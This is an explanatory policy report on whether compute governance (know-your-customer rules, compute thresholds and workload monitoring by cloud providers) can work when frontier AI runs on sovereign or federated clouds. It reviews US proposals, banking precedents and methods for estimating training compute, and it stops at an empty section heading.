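# Can compute governance work when frontier AI runs on federated sovereign clouds?

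## What compute governance needs from a cloud, and what sovereign and federated clouds change

Compute governance means overseeing advanced artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. "Compute" means processing power, and also the total number of arithmetic operations that go into a model. Developers need it for training, in which a model learns from data, and for inference, in which the finished model answers users' requests. Both run on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which operators install by the thousand in data centres. Many developers rent these chips from cloud companies, so governments have considered making those companies identify their customers, record how much compute they sell, and report or stop certain jobs.

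Most plans for governing compute through cloud providers assume a handful of very large ones, known as hyperscalers. The market leaders, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, are all American. Many governments now want alternatives. Some are paying for sovereign clouds, which are subject to the government's own law and not to a foreign state's. Others are encouraging federated clouds, in which separately owned providers work together under common technical and trust rules. With a hyperscaler, one company holds the customer's contract, measures their usage and can cut off their access. The further a cloud departs from that arrangement, the less clear it is who could carry out a government's instructions.

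### Why chips became a point of control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an early and full statement of the case for compute governance, bases that case on four properties of compute. Large training runs are detectable because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of power. Chips are excludable, meaning their owner can deny others access to them, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to restrict. Compute is also easy to measure, and the chip supply chain has very few firms at its critical steps.

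The concentration of the supply chain is the most striking of these properties. Nvidia, an American company, leads the design of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their manufacture. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) notes that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC still fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and Nvidia's products account for more than 60 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and demand exceeds supply, according to *Topic Overview* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. A government that can instruct two or three of these firms can influence most of the world's AI chips before anyone switches them on.

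The buildings are also hard to hide. Edwards (2026) reported in *America's biggest data centers use as much power as entire countries* that a Harvard-led team used satellite images to find 403 hyperscale data centres in the United States. The team estimated that they consumed about 82 terawatt-hours in a year, or 1.8 percent of the country's electricity. Satellite images do not show whose model is running inside, so a regulator needs that information from the operator.

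Chips also don't always stay in the places listed on their paperwork. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cited an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, in violation of American export controls. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents for the period through 2025 (one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip launched in 2023). The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. Chips are therefore much harder to count after they have been resold than when they leave the factory. Even lawful operators disclose little. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten specialists, three of them at hyperscalers, and none would or could say how many GPUs a given cloud region contained.

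### The three tools

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule, an idea borrowed from banking, requires a compute provider to verify who is renting its machines. As in banking, the hard part is that the name on the account may belong to a shell company or a reseller, so the provider also has to find the beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately controls the customer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposed that compute providers secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers do, and act against those who break the rules. KYC is the record-keeping part, and the other roles depend on it because a regulator can do little about an alarming job without knowing who is running it.

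A compute threshold attaches legal duties to models whose training used more than a set number of operations. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the best-known threshold is the European Union's, at 10^25 FLOP. A training run's total is the number of chips, multiplied by the operations each can perform per second, the fraction of that speed reached in practice, and the number of seconds. An H100 is rated at roughly 10^15 operations per second for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If a developer gets 40 percent of that speed from 10,000 H100s, the cluster performs 4 × 10^18 operations per second and reaches 10^25 in about 29 days. A cloud company that rents out all 10,000 chips can do this calculation from its own billing records. If four companies rent out 2,500 chips each, each calculates a total of 2.5 × 10^24, a quarter of the threshold, and has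 no reason to suspect that the whole run reached it.

In workload monitoring, a provider tries to infer the type and size of a customer's job from signals it can see. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that providers can do this without reading the customer's code or data. They can use non-confidential information, most of which they already have, to distinguish large-scale training from inference and to estimate the compute used. Monitoring would catch a developer who does not report a run that crosses a threshold. It depends on one operator seeing enough of the job to recognise it.

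### Sovereign clouds and federated clouds

Sovereignty concerns whose law and staff control a cloud, while federation concerns how many owners it has. A national cloud run by a single state-owned company is sovereign without being federated. If a group of small firms all resold AWS capacity, their cloud would be federated but hardly sovereign. Sovereignty also comes in degrees. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes a range from full domestic control to managed interdependence with foreign providers.

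AWS, Microsoft and Google all sell ring-fenced versions of their clouds, with local data storage and, in Europe, operations typically limited to staff based in the EU. S&P Global, the financial information company, judged that most of these offers remain under American jurisdiction and still depend technically on the parent company. Whoever runs the control plane, the software that allocates machines, directs data and enforces policies, controls the cloud. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, which also covers products from Nvidia and OpenAI, finds that such schemes increase domestic control, within limits. The more effective the ring-fencing is, the less the American parent can see and report, which is a problem for compute governance.

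Domestically owned clouds such as OVHcloud in France and IONOS in Germany go further. S&P Global credits them with legal independence, but finds that they lack the scale and AI capabilities of the American platforms. A regulator would still deal with one company that signs the contract, meters use and can close the account, but a different government can give that company orders.

LUMI, a supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, belongs to a joint undertaking of European governments and has 11,912 GPUs made by AMD, an American company. Lehdonvirta and colleagues thought it large enough to be a serious alternative to the hyperscalers for AI development. Its public owners can know their users well, but a KYC rule written for companies that sell cloud services may not cover them.

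A federation of small providers is the hardest case. For example, four companies in four countries might each have 2,500 GPUs, list them in a shared catalogue and accept one another's logins. A customer could sign up with one company, or with a broker, and run jobs on all four. Even a diligent company would then hold only a quarter of the information that a hyperscaler would have. Gaia-X, a European project, has tried to write common trust rules for such federations.

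### Three levels of sovereignty

*AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, a group centred on the University of Oxford, offers the most useful way to sort these cases. It splits the question of who has compute sovereignty into three parts: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the chip vendors. The group applied this to nine public cloud providers with about 70 percent of the world market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they found 225 cloud regions (clusters of linked data centres), of which 132 had AI chips. Those 132 regions were in 33 countries, only 24 of which had hardware suited to training.

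A facility can be sovereign at one level and dependent at the next:

| Facility | Territory | Provider | Chip vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US hyperscaler's region in Germany | German | American | American |
| An OVHcloud data centre in France | French | French | American, typically Nvidia |
| LUMI | Finnish | European public bodies | American (AMD) |
| Huawei's site at Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Chinese | Chinese | Chinese |

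Only the Chinese site is domestic throughout, and this limits its scale. Epoch AI estimates that it has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. Even Huawei has foreign suppliers further down its supply chain. Epoch AI expects the company to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent by 2028 if it loses access to foreign memory chips.

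Each level gives a government a different kind of control. A government can send inspectors to data centres on its territory, take their operators to court and, as a last resort, cut off their power. Lehdonvirta and colleagues say that territorial jurisdiction is the most enforceable kind, and that small states have it as well as large ones. A country that hosts training chips could, for instance, require an audit before a training run begins. The provider's home government can send orders to its head office about machines abroad. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 already allows warrants for data that American companies hold, wherever the server is. The chip vendor's home government can stop further deliveries, but it has far less control over chips that customers have already installed.

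We can roughly measure how often the first two levels diverge. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects but accounted for 48 percent of total investment value, a proxy for computing capacity. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of value was 56 percent. Domestic operators accounted for 11 percent of overall value and Chinese operators for 5 percent. The data come from public announcements up to the third quarter of 2024, and the operators behind 36 percent of the value could not be identified, so the domestic share may well be too low. Still, an American rule addressed to American companies could reach a good deal of the compute that governments have welcomed into their countries in the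 name of sovereignty.

However, a government can claim reach over a cloud without controlling it. Liu and Turobov (2026) make a similar point about the whole AI supply chain in *AI supply chain country report*. They write that neither hosting a position in the chain nor being home to the company that holds it establishes government control on its own. Companies based in Switzerland hold nine positions, while Swiss territory hosts one. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, with one position held by its companies and four on its territory.

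### How much frontier AI has moved

At the end of 2026, frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) mostly does not run on federated sovereign clouds, contrary to the premise of this report's title.

Location is the easiest thing to check. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance in the United States in March 2025 and about 15 percent in China. Germany, Japan and France, long prominent in scientific supercomputing, had become marginal by May 2025, according to Epoch AI. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated from customs records that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, leaving about 18 percent for all other countries. If American companies run around half of that remainder, as they did in the sample of Richardson and colleagues, then less than a tenth of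 the world's AI compute is outside both countries and not run by American companies. This is a guess from two datasets that measure different things, but the order of magnitude is probably right.

Ownership of AI compute has been moving away from a scenario in which frontier AI runs on federated sovereign clouds. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 63 percent of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71 percent at the end of 2025. Europe, where much of the talk of federation comes from, has little AI compute to federate so far. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together have less computing power than one site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* expects Europe to have about 2 gigawatts of AI data centres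 at the end of 2026. OpenAI alone was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

That last figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimates how much compute five leading developers use, rather than own. It estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, and the AI laboratories of Meta and SpaceX 1 million and 0.6 million respectively. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this compute and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. All five providers are American, so two of the most important developers have the arrangement that the three tools depend on.

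Where each model was trained is harder to establish. A chart Poleg drew from Epoch's data in August 2026 assigns nearly all estimated frontier training compute to the United States and China, but it sorts models by associated country, not by where the data centre is. S&P Global names Mistral in France and the Falcon models of the United Arab Emirates as the notable exceptions to American and Chinese dominance. On this evidence, very little frontier training has moved to sovereign clouds, and there is no sign that any has moved to a federation of small providers.

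The scenario is still worth taking seriously. Inference spreads more easily than training, because users notice delay when the server is far away and some public bodies cannot send their data abroad. Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that most AI compute probably goes to organizations other than the frontier developers. According to Epoch figures reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang 2026), the 60-odd giant sites that are working or under construction correspond to only about 27 percent of the world's deployed AI compute. Most of it is in places that attract less attention. Europe 2031 forecasts almost 21 gigawatts in Europe by 2031, including gigawatt-scale projects in France and Portugal, and the EU is planning public "gigafactories". Rules that legislators write now will probably still be in force when those sites open.

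### Four questions for any cloud

Whether a cloud can support the three tools depends on the answers to four questions. The federation of four companies with 2,500 GPUs each shows why those questions matter.

With a hyperscaler, the company that holds the contract knows who the customer is. In the federation, the member or broker that opened the account knows. The other three members may receive only a digital credential showing that someone else has checked the customer, in which case their knowledge is only as reliable as the weakest check in the group.

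Each of the four meters shows 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP for the month. The federation can calculate the total only if its members use a common identifier for the customer and someone has both the duty and the legal right to combine their records. The developer already knows the total, so a threshold law that relies on developers to report their own compute can work without the cloud's help, provided that they are honest and within the law's reach.

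Every operator can monitor its own machines and network links. Whether an operator hosting a quarter of a large training run can recognize it as part of one is a technical question, and the answer depends partly on how much the customer encrypts.

A state that claims jurisdiction over a data centre may be unable to compel a stop. Richardson and colleagues distinguish the claim from actual control, which depends on the state's enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. Several states may also claim the same facility. One order to a hyperscaler's head office can close an account in all its regions the same afternoon. In the federation, the order has to reach four companies under four legal systems, and a developer who loses access to one may continue more slowly with the other three.

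## How American proposals would make cloud providers identify their customers

In 2023, American cloud companies had no duty to check who was renting their AI chips. Export controls stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same chips remotely from an American provider. Several American proposals since then would have made providers identify such customers. The proposals differ in which customers they cover and how much providers would have to learn about them, and most have not become law.

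### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim (2023) set out the most detailed design in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They wanted the US government to require know-your-customer checks only from providers with enough AI chips to train a frontier model, and only for customers whose use reaches a compute threshold. They suggested starting with the amount of compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2. They cited an estimate that training GPT-4 cost $50 million, so they expected the scheme to cover a handful of models and a few large providers, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Government and industry would review the threshold regularly, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability.

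A customer above the threshold would give the provider its company name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number, and lists of its directors and senior managers. The provider would also collect the names, dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government ID numbers of key personnel and all beneficial owners. The US Treasury defines a beneficial owner as anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or owns or controls at least 25 percent of it. The provider would then check these details against government registers at home and abroad. Egan and Heim expected little difficulty, since companies already give their banks most of this information.

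The customer's purpose is harder to check. Customers would describe in general terms what they wanted the compute for, and providers would look into anyone the customers sublet it to. But cloud companies promise their customers confidentiality, and some sell confidential computing, which prevents the provider from seeing a customer's code and data. Egan and Heim suggested comparing the stated purpose with details of the order, such as how many chips the customer rents and how it wants them connected.

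Cloud companies can measure a customer's use against the threshold because they bill for chips by the hour, and chip-hours convert into operations. For H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed, as in the earlier example, the threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about 6.9 million chip-hours. Egan and Heim proposed warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer running 10,000 H100s continuously would trigger the first warning after about two weeks and the second after 23 days, and would reach the threshold on day 29. If the customer had not passed the identity checks by then, the provider would have to end its access.

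In practice, Egan and Heim expected providers to know much earlier, because chips were scarce and orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually went through a sales team. They also expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less compute than the threshold or far more.

The tally overstates the size of individual models. Developers also rent chips for experiments and repeated attempts, so their total use may be two to four times the compute in the training run. This error is tolerable for an identity check because, at worst, a provider asks a few extra companies to identify themselves. It would matter more if regulators used the same figure to decide which models had to meet costly safety rules.

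Providers would report only customers who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Warning signs would include strong ties to a country of concern, funding of unclear origin, an order much larger than current frontier models need, and being on the US sanctions list or the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply with controlled goods without a licence. Egan and Heim also wanted export rules to bar providers from selling above-threshold compute to companies on the Entity List without a licence. The government could order a provider to pause or stop service to any customer that broke the scheme's rules.

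They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers. A provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any time and can see how much the customer uses it, but a chip that has been exported cannot be recalled. They feared that a ban would take business from American companies and push China to concentrate on its own chips.

The scheme covers training but not inference, an omission that matters more now than it did in 2023. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, argue that developers and users increasingly improve a model's performance after training, for instance by spending more compute on each answer. They cite a small, freely available model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini when researchers applied such a technique. A customer could do this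 with far fewer chips than it takes to train a frontier model, and so stay far below Egan and Heim's threshold. Inference is also the work most likely to move to national clouds.

### The Commerce Department's proposal of 2024

In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, published a draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It combined two presidential orders. President Trump issued the first in January 2021 to deal with foreign hackers who rent American servers, use them for an attack and quickly move to new ones. President Biden issued the second, on AI, in October 2023.

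Because the draft grew out of cybersecurity, it was much broader than Egan and Heim's scheme. It applied to infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning rented computing on which customers can run software of their choice. This included ordinary web servers and free trials as well as clusters of AI chips, and the identity checks applied no matter how much compute a customer used.

Each American provider would have had to write a customer identification program. The provider would collect every customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, source of payment and the IP addresses used to manage the account. It would also verify the identities of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, using methods suited to its own risks. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security left out national identity numbers, which it thought too burdensome to verify. A provider unable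 to verify a customer's identity could refuse the account, or monitor it while trying again. Providers would keep their records for two years after the customer last used or closed the account, and would tell Commerce each year how often verification had failed.

Providers would also have had to report any deal they knew could allow a foreign customer to train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. A provider would have counted as knowing this if it was aware of a high probability that it was true, and the government could infer that awareness if the provider had deliberately avoided the facts. The report would have identified the customer and disclosed that the training run existed. The bureau planned to publish the technical definition of such a model later, possibly with a compute threshold.

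The draft also covered resellers, which buy cloud capacity and sell it on. An American reseller would count as a provider and have the same duties, although it could adopt its supplier's identification program. A foreign reseller of an American cloud would need a program that met the American standard, and would have to report large AI training runs to its supplier. A supplier that received evidence that a foreign reseller was not running such a program would have to end the relationship within 30 days. The rule would therefore have reached foreign resellers through their contracts with American companies.

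However, the bureau specified that a foreign subsidiary of an American provider was not itself an American provider. A hyperscaler that set up a German company to run a sovereign cloud might therefore have taken that cloud outside the rule, unless the German company counted as a reseller of its parent's services. A wholly European cloud such as OVHcloud would have had no duties for machines it owned and ran in Europe.

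The draft did not become law in the form Commerce proposed. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden order that had called for the AI training reports, but the 2021 order remained in place. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025), an academic proposal with sample legislation, still includes KYC among its rules for a cloud market it describes as unregulated.

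### The chip rule and the cloud bill of 2026

A narrower KYC requirement did take effect on 15 January 2026, as a condition on selling chips to China. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed it would deny licences to export chips like Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the bureau now considers applications case by case if the exporter meets a list of conditions.

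Among other things, the exporter must submit a description of the buyer's KYC procedures, which must prevent military users and organisations on American blacklists from using the chips remotely. The exporter must also list intended remote customers located or headquartered in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not pass on the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of models trained on them to users not disclosed in the licence application, unless the bureau agrees.

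Staff at a data centre operator in China carry out these checks. The exporter collects a description of the checks and sends it to Washington. The bureau plans to confirm the certifications routinely, by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. But American officials will find it difficult to audit a Chinese company's customer files, so their main leverage is the power to refuse the next licence application.

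Even so, this approach is useful for sovereign clouds because it ties the duty to the chip. A provider with no American owner, and no American contracts other than for hardware, could still have to identify its customers. So far the condition covers only sales to China and Macau under this licensing policy. The law firm Miller & Chevalier notes that a January 2025 due diligence rule had already introduced a know-your-customer (KYC) vetting form elsewhere in the chip trade.

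In June 2026 Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, introduced a bill that would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by customers associated with American adversaries. Current law generally forbids companies to disclose customers' content or records to the government, according to Gottheimer's office (*Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole*, 2026). A provider that suspects a Chinese military supplier of renting its chips therefore takes a legal risk by reporting it.

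The U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026) would create an exception to that ban. The House referred it to the Judiciary Committee on 30 June 2026, and the official record from early July shows no further action.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), a draft from January, would have given Commerce 180 days to write rules making providers verify foreign customers and alert intelligence agencies to those associated with certain foreign entities. In the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026), Moolenaar said that the bill would "require" cloud platforms to verify their users' identities, but that describes the January draft.

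The voluntary bill is much weaker. A provider that never asks who its customers are will have little to report, and one that does ask may not report a large customer for fear of losing the account. The bill would also protect companies only from American law, so a European provider that sent its customers' records to the US government would still have to answer to European data-protection authorities.

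### Objections on privacy and cost

Most of the published criticism concerns the 2024 draft. i2Coalition (2024), an association of internet infrastructure companies, had "grave concerns" about harm to businesses and to privacy-conscious users worldwide. In *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the think tank ITIF shared the government's goal but argued that collecting and sharing customer information would create new privacy risks. It also expected the measures to be ineffective and to make American cloud companies less competitive.

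In response to the privacy objection, the bureau said providers would have to store the records securely and restrict access to people who needed them. This does not fully answer the objection, because securely stored records can still leak, and the draft would have required identity records for every small website's hosting account. The criticism applies much less to Egan and Heim's scheme, which would cover companies that spend tens of millions of dollars on compute. These companies have a weak claim to anonymity, and providers would count their usage from billing records, without reading their code or data.

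Broader rules also cost more. The bureau estimated that its draft would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. It reached the upper figure by adding all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers to 25 core providers, although it thought most of the resellers did not sell cloud services. The wide range suggests that Commerce did not know who was reselling American cloud capacity. Broad KYC rules can become expensive, as they have in banking. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $274.1 billion worldwide on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022, including $40.7 billion in the United States.

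ITIF's point about competitiveness has become stronger since 2024. Egan and Heim had conceded that if the United States acted alone, customers who cared most about privacy might move to countries with lighter rules, so they wanted allies to adopt similar schemes. Those customers can now move to sovereign clouds, which providers market partly on freedom from American law. The danger is real for inference and smaller training runs, but still small for frontier training because few clouds outside the United States and China have enough chips.

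Some companies that responded to an earlier consultation in 2021 argued that skilled attackers would evade identity checks. That is a good argument about a hacker who needs one server for a weekend and may pay with a stolen card, but it is less convincing about a developer who has to negotiate a contract to use thousands of chips for a month.

### Identity checks in a federation

In the earlier example of a four-company federation, each company rents 2,500 H100s to the same developer. Each can ask for proof of incorporation and look up the owners, just as a hyperscaler would. But each would count only a quarter of the threshold, too little to trigger Egan and Heim's first warning, which comes at 50 percent. Splitting the order equally among three companies would be enough to avoid that warning.

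American banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers began to divide their money among several accounts or days to avoid the reports. Banks call this structuring. Egan and Heim expected AI developers to try splitting up their training in a similar way. They thought this would be inconvenient because training works best on one large, tightly connected cluster, but it becomes less so as developers get better at training across several sites.

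Providers could partly remedy this without sharing records by starting identity checks at 10 percent of the threshold. If Egan and Heim are right that few customers fall between very small and very large, this would subject few additional companies to checks. A developer would then have to divide its order among more than ten providers to avoid being checked. Each provider that checked would know who the customer was, but still not how much compute it had rented across all providers.

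To work out a customer's total chip-hours, providers have to compare records. Egan and Heim suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names that appear on both their customer lists without showing each other the rest. The companies would still have to add up the customer's chip-hours. The method also fails if the developer signs up with each provider through a different shell company, so providers would have to match beneficial owners as well as account names. They would also need legal permission. In the United States, antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors, although regulators have said that companies may share information about cybersecurity threats. A federation across four countries would have to satisfy four sets of competition and privacy authorities.

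Resellers cause a different problem because the company that owns the chips sees one large account, which might represent a thousand small businesses or a single AI developer. Under the 2024 draft, a German broker that resold AWS capacity would have had to identify its customers to the American standard or lose its supply. It could have resold OVHcloud and IONOS capacity without that duty. Egan and Heim's proposal to require providers to look into subletting would help, but only if the scheme covers the provider.

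When a member of a federation accepts a partner's digital credential, it may not know the customer's name or who owns the customer. Without the name, it cannot check the customer against its own country's sanctions list. These lists also differ between countries, so a French company may not break French law by serving a developer on the American Entity List.

The table shows how each check fares.

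| Check | Orders split among providers | Purchase through a reseller | Customer vouched for by a partner cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company identity | Works at each provider | Only the reseller holds the documents | Only the partner holds the documents |
| Beneficial owner | Works, but separate shell companies may look unrelated | As good as the reseller's check | As good as the partner's check |
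| Sanctions screening | Works at each provider | Reseller must screen or pass on names | Partner must screen or pass on names |
| Compute total | Needs shared records | Chip owner sees the reseller's total only | Needs shared records |
| Cutting off access | Needs action by every provider | Chip owner can cut off the reseller and all its customers | Each host can reject the credential |

International banking standards suggest a rule for the last column. A bank may rely on another institution's identity check, but it remains responsible for the result and must be able to obtain the underlying documents on request. If a federation adopted this rule, a member could accept a partner's credential and still identify the customer behind it when a regulator asked. The partner would need its customers' permission, or a legal duty, to hand over the documents.

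### What banking's record suggests

Banks have operated under American reporting rules since the early 1970s, but the rules had little effect for more than a decade because regulators did not enforce them. According to Egan and Heim, after the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985, banks began to file many more reports and customers became more evasive. Congress later made it a crime to split up transactions to avoid the reports, a practice known as structuring.

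In 1989 the G7 governments created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to make countries' rules more consistent. Its members put its 40 recommendations, which include identity checks on customers, into national law. Assessors from other countries then review whether each country has the required laws and whether they work. The FATF also publishes a high-risk list of countries with serious failings and asks its members to treat business from them with extra care. In August 2023 the list consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. National financial intelligence units exchange information through a separate body, the Egmont Group, which has 166 members.

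This system has been much better at getting countries to pass laws than at making those laws work. In a 2022 review of its own standards, the FATF found that about three-quarters of countries had put its recommendations into law satisfactorily, up from about a third in 2012. Company ownership was a particular weakness, as only about half of countries had adequate laws for identifying a company's real owners, and fewer than one in ten identified them effectively.

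Egan and Heim hoped that a US register of beneficial owners, which opened in January 2024, would help cloud companies identify the people behind shell companies. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting to the register. Regulators are also still revising the basic rules. Debevoise's *Treasury's 2026 Regulatory Plan* (2026) describes proposals to change banks' anti-money-laundering programs and to extend identity checks to companies that issue payment stablecoins, a form of digital money.

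Compute should be easier to monitor than banking in one respect, because only a few dozen organisations in the world can afford to train a frontier model, while banks have to watch an enormous number of payments. Egan and Heim thought a government team could investigate individual customers and make spot checks, which would be unworkable for ordinary bank accounts.

International enforcement would be harder to arrange. Egan and Heim proposed a body like the FATF for compute, but no such body exists. When a country ignores the FATF, foreign banks can become wary of its banks, which affects its whole economy at once. The nearest equivalent for compute would be Egan and Heim's suggestion that the United States withhold chips from countries and companies that refuse to take part. But a cloud provider with enough chips could continue without checking its customers until it wanted to buy more.

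## What a cloud provider can tell about a workload

A cloud provider can use identity checks to find out who is renting its chips, but applying a compute threshold also requires knowing what the customer is running and how many operations the job has used. Providers already collect much of the evidence for this to bill customers and keep their machines working. That evidence is less reliable when the customer, or the provider itself, has a reason to mislead.

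### The four roles

*Governing Through the Cloud* gave providers four roles: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer.

A cloud provider acting as a securer protects the developer's model from theft with guards, firewalls and up-to-date firmware (the software built into the hardware). If customers are careful, a good provider's normal defences would stop most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not state-backed hackers.

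A cloud provider acting as a record keeper logs who used which machines and for how long. After an accident, a regulator could use these records to trace a harmful model to its developer. A provider acting as a verifier also checks what customers tell it. For example, if a developer says it trained several small models, the provider can check whether its records fit that claim or look more like one large training run.

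A cloud provider acting as an enforcer can slow a job, stop it or close the account. It could also refuse to rent out enough chips for a run above the threshold until the developer shows it has notified the government. Providers routinely close accounts, but they cannot yet block a specific model because they do not normally know which model a customer is running.

A provider could fill any of these roles without sending everything to the government. A law could make providers keep records and release them only under a warrant, or require immediate reports only for very large training runs.

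The proposal also covers companies that train models in their own data centres, but such a company would be verifying itself. A sovereign cloud has the same problem if the state that owns it is also paying for the model.

### Signs of training and inference

During inference, a model makes only a forward pass, which computes an output from text. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each of the model's weights should change, and an update, which changes them. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a text takes roughly three times as much as running inference on it. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) argues that this extra work makes training hard to hide, because a developer who left it out would no longer be training the model.

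A provider's first clue is the order itself, because a customer who rents tens of thousands of chips with very fast connections between them probably intends to train a large model. *Governing Through the Cloud* predicted that frontier training would keep the chips almost constantly busy, produce regular traffic between machines and exchange little data with the internet. A service that answers users' questions constantly exchanges data with them, and demand for it usually rises and falls during the day.

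A provider's billing records show the chips and hours a customer used, and customers can hardly falsify them. Monitoring systems record power draw and network traffic, which engineers use to find faults. Some providers also record how busy each chip is and how fast it moves data in and out of memory. In six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024, large and small providers said they often used such data to understand customers' workloads and improve their services.

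### Estimating the compute

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips, their rated speed, the training time and the utilisation, which is the share of the rated speed reached in practice. If a customer trains a model on 60,000 H100s, each rated at 10^15 FLOP per second, for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 34 percent utilisation, the total is 60,000 × 10^15 × 7.8 million × 0.34, or about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

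*Governing Through the Cloud* used the same cluster to illustrate a run of 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold in President Biden's revoked order. Even specialists' round figures can therefore differ by more than half. Most of the uncertainty comes from utilisation, which the JRC puts at between 20 and 60 percent for language models. Across that range, the total could be from 0.9 to 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP. A provider that knew only the number of chips and the dates could be sure the run was far above the EU's threshold of 10^25, but not that it had reached 10^26.

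A provider's estimate of total compute also depends on the number format the workload uses. Chips like the H100 work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a provider that assumed the wrong format could be off by a factor of two. The JRC suggests assuming the smaller format when jobs with different formats share a chip, which may overstate the total but is unlikely to miss a large run.

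PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the EU's guidelines require estimates to be accurate to within 30 percent. To get that close, a provider would have to measure utilisation, which it can do from the chips' counters or from the flow of data through their memory. Power draw is a rougher guide, because a chip that uses twice as much power does not necessarily do twice as much work.

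Developers have a second method, which providers usually cannot use because it needs confidential details. They multiply the model's active parameters (the weights it uses on each pass) by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data, and by six. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation. When the JRC compared the two methods on 23 models, the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A regulator could therefore ask the developer for one estimate and the provider for the other, and investigate if they differed widely.

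The JRC recommends the hardware method for regulation because it is simple and exposes fewer trade secrets. It also advises regulators to accept averages for a whole cluster, because a log for each chip would be unmanageable with 100,000 GPUs, where some part of the hardware fails about every 30 minutes.

A provider can work out how much compute a single job used only if it knows which machines worked on that job. Otherwise, it knows only that the job used no more than the customer's total. Providers therefore need to classify workloads as well as measure them.

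### Experiments on workload classification

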